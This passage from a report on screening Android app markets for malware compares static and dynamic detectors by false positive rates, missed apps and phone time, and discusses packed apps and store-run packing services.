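| Dynamic detector flags it | 925 | 9,801 | 9% | 1,667 hours |
| Both flag it | 822 | 431 | 66% | 87 hours |
| Either flags it | 992 | 13,726 | 7% | 1,579 hours |

Requiring both detectors to flag an app lowers the false positive rate to 0.4% and needs only about a twentieth of the phone time, because the market runs only the 5,245 apps that the static classifier flagged. It also misses 178 malicious apps, 67 more than the static classifier alone. The calculation assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes, but both may well flag an unusual but harmless app, so the true false positive rate is probably higher. The rates also come from different collections of apps.

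Published false positive rates can be much lower. DroidSieve wrongly flagged 2 of 25,493 benign apps in its best test, or 0.008%. But the malware in that test was not deliberately obfuscated, and the training and test apps came from the same collection. On another collection the rate was 0.226%, which would mean 224 false alarms instead of 8 in the hypothetical market.

For packed apps, the static classifier has little more than the manifest to go on, so the obvious rule is to run all of them. Whether this is practical depends on how many there are. In 2024, Asghari and Zhao found signs of packing in 2% of 4,428 apps from an international store and in 59% of 7,913 from the Chinese 360 App Store. The second figure may be unusually high even for China, because 360 also sells a packer. In a market with 100,000 apps, running every packed one for a minute would take about 31 hours at the first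 rate and 980 hours at the second. A false positive rate of 9.9% would mean wrongly flagging about 190 and 5,800 apps, respectively. The real numbers could well be worse, because the 2018 test did not measure the dynamic detector on packed apps.

A company that runs both an app store and a packing service can screen apps more easily, because it receives the original APK before packing it and can run an ordinary static classifier on readable code. Qihoo, which runs the 360 store, and Tencent already refused known malware in the test by Dong and colleagues. Such screening doesn't catch malware whose authors write their own packers, so the store needs dynamic analysis most for those apps.
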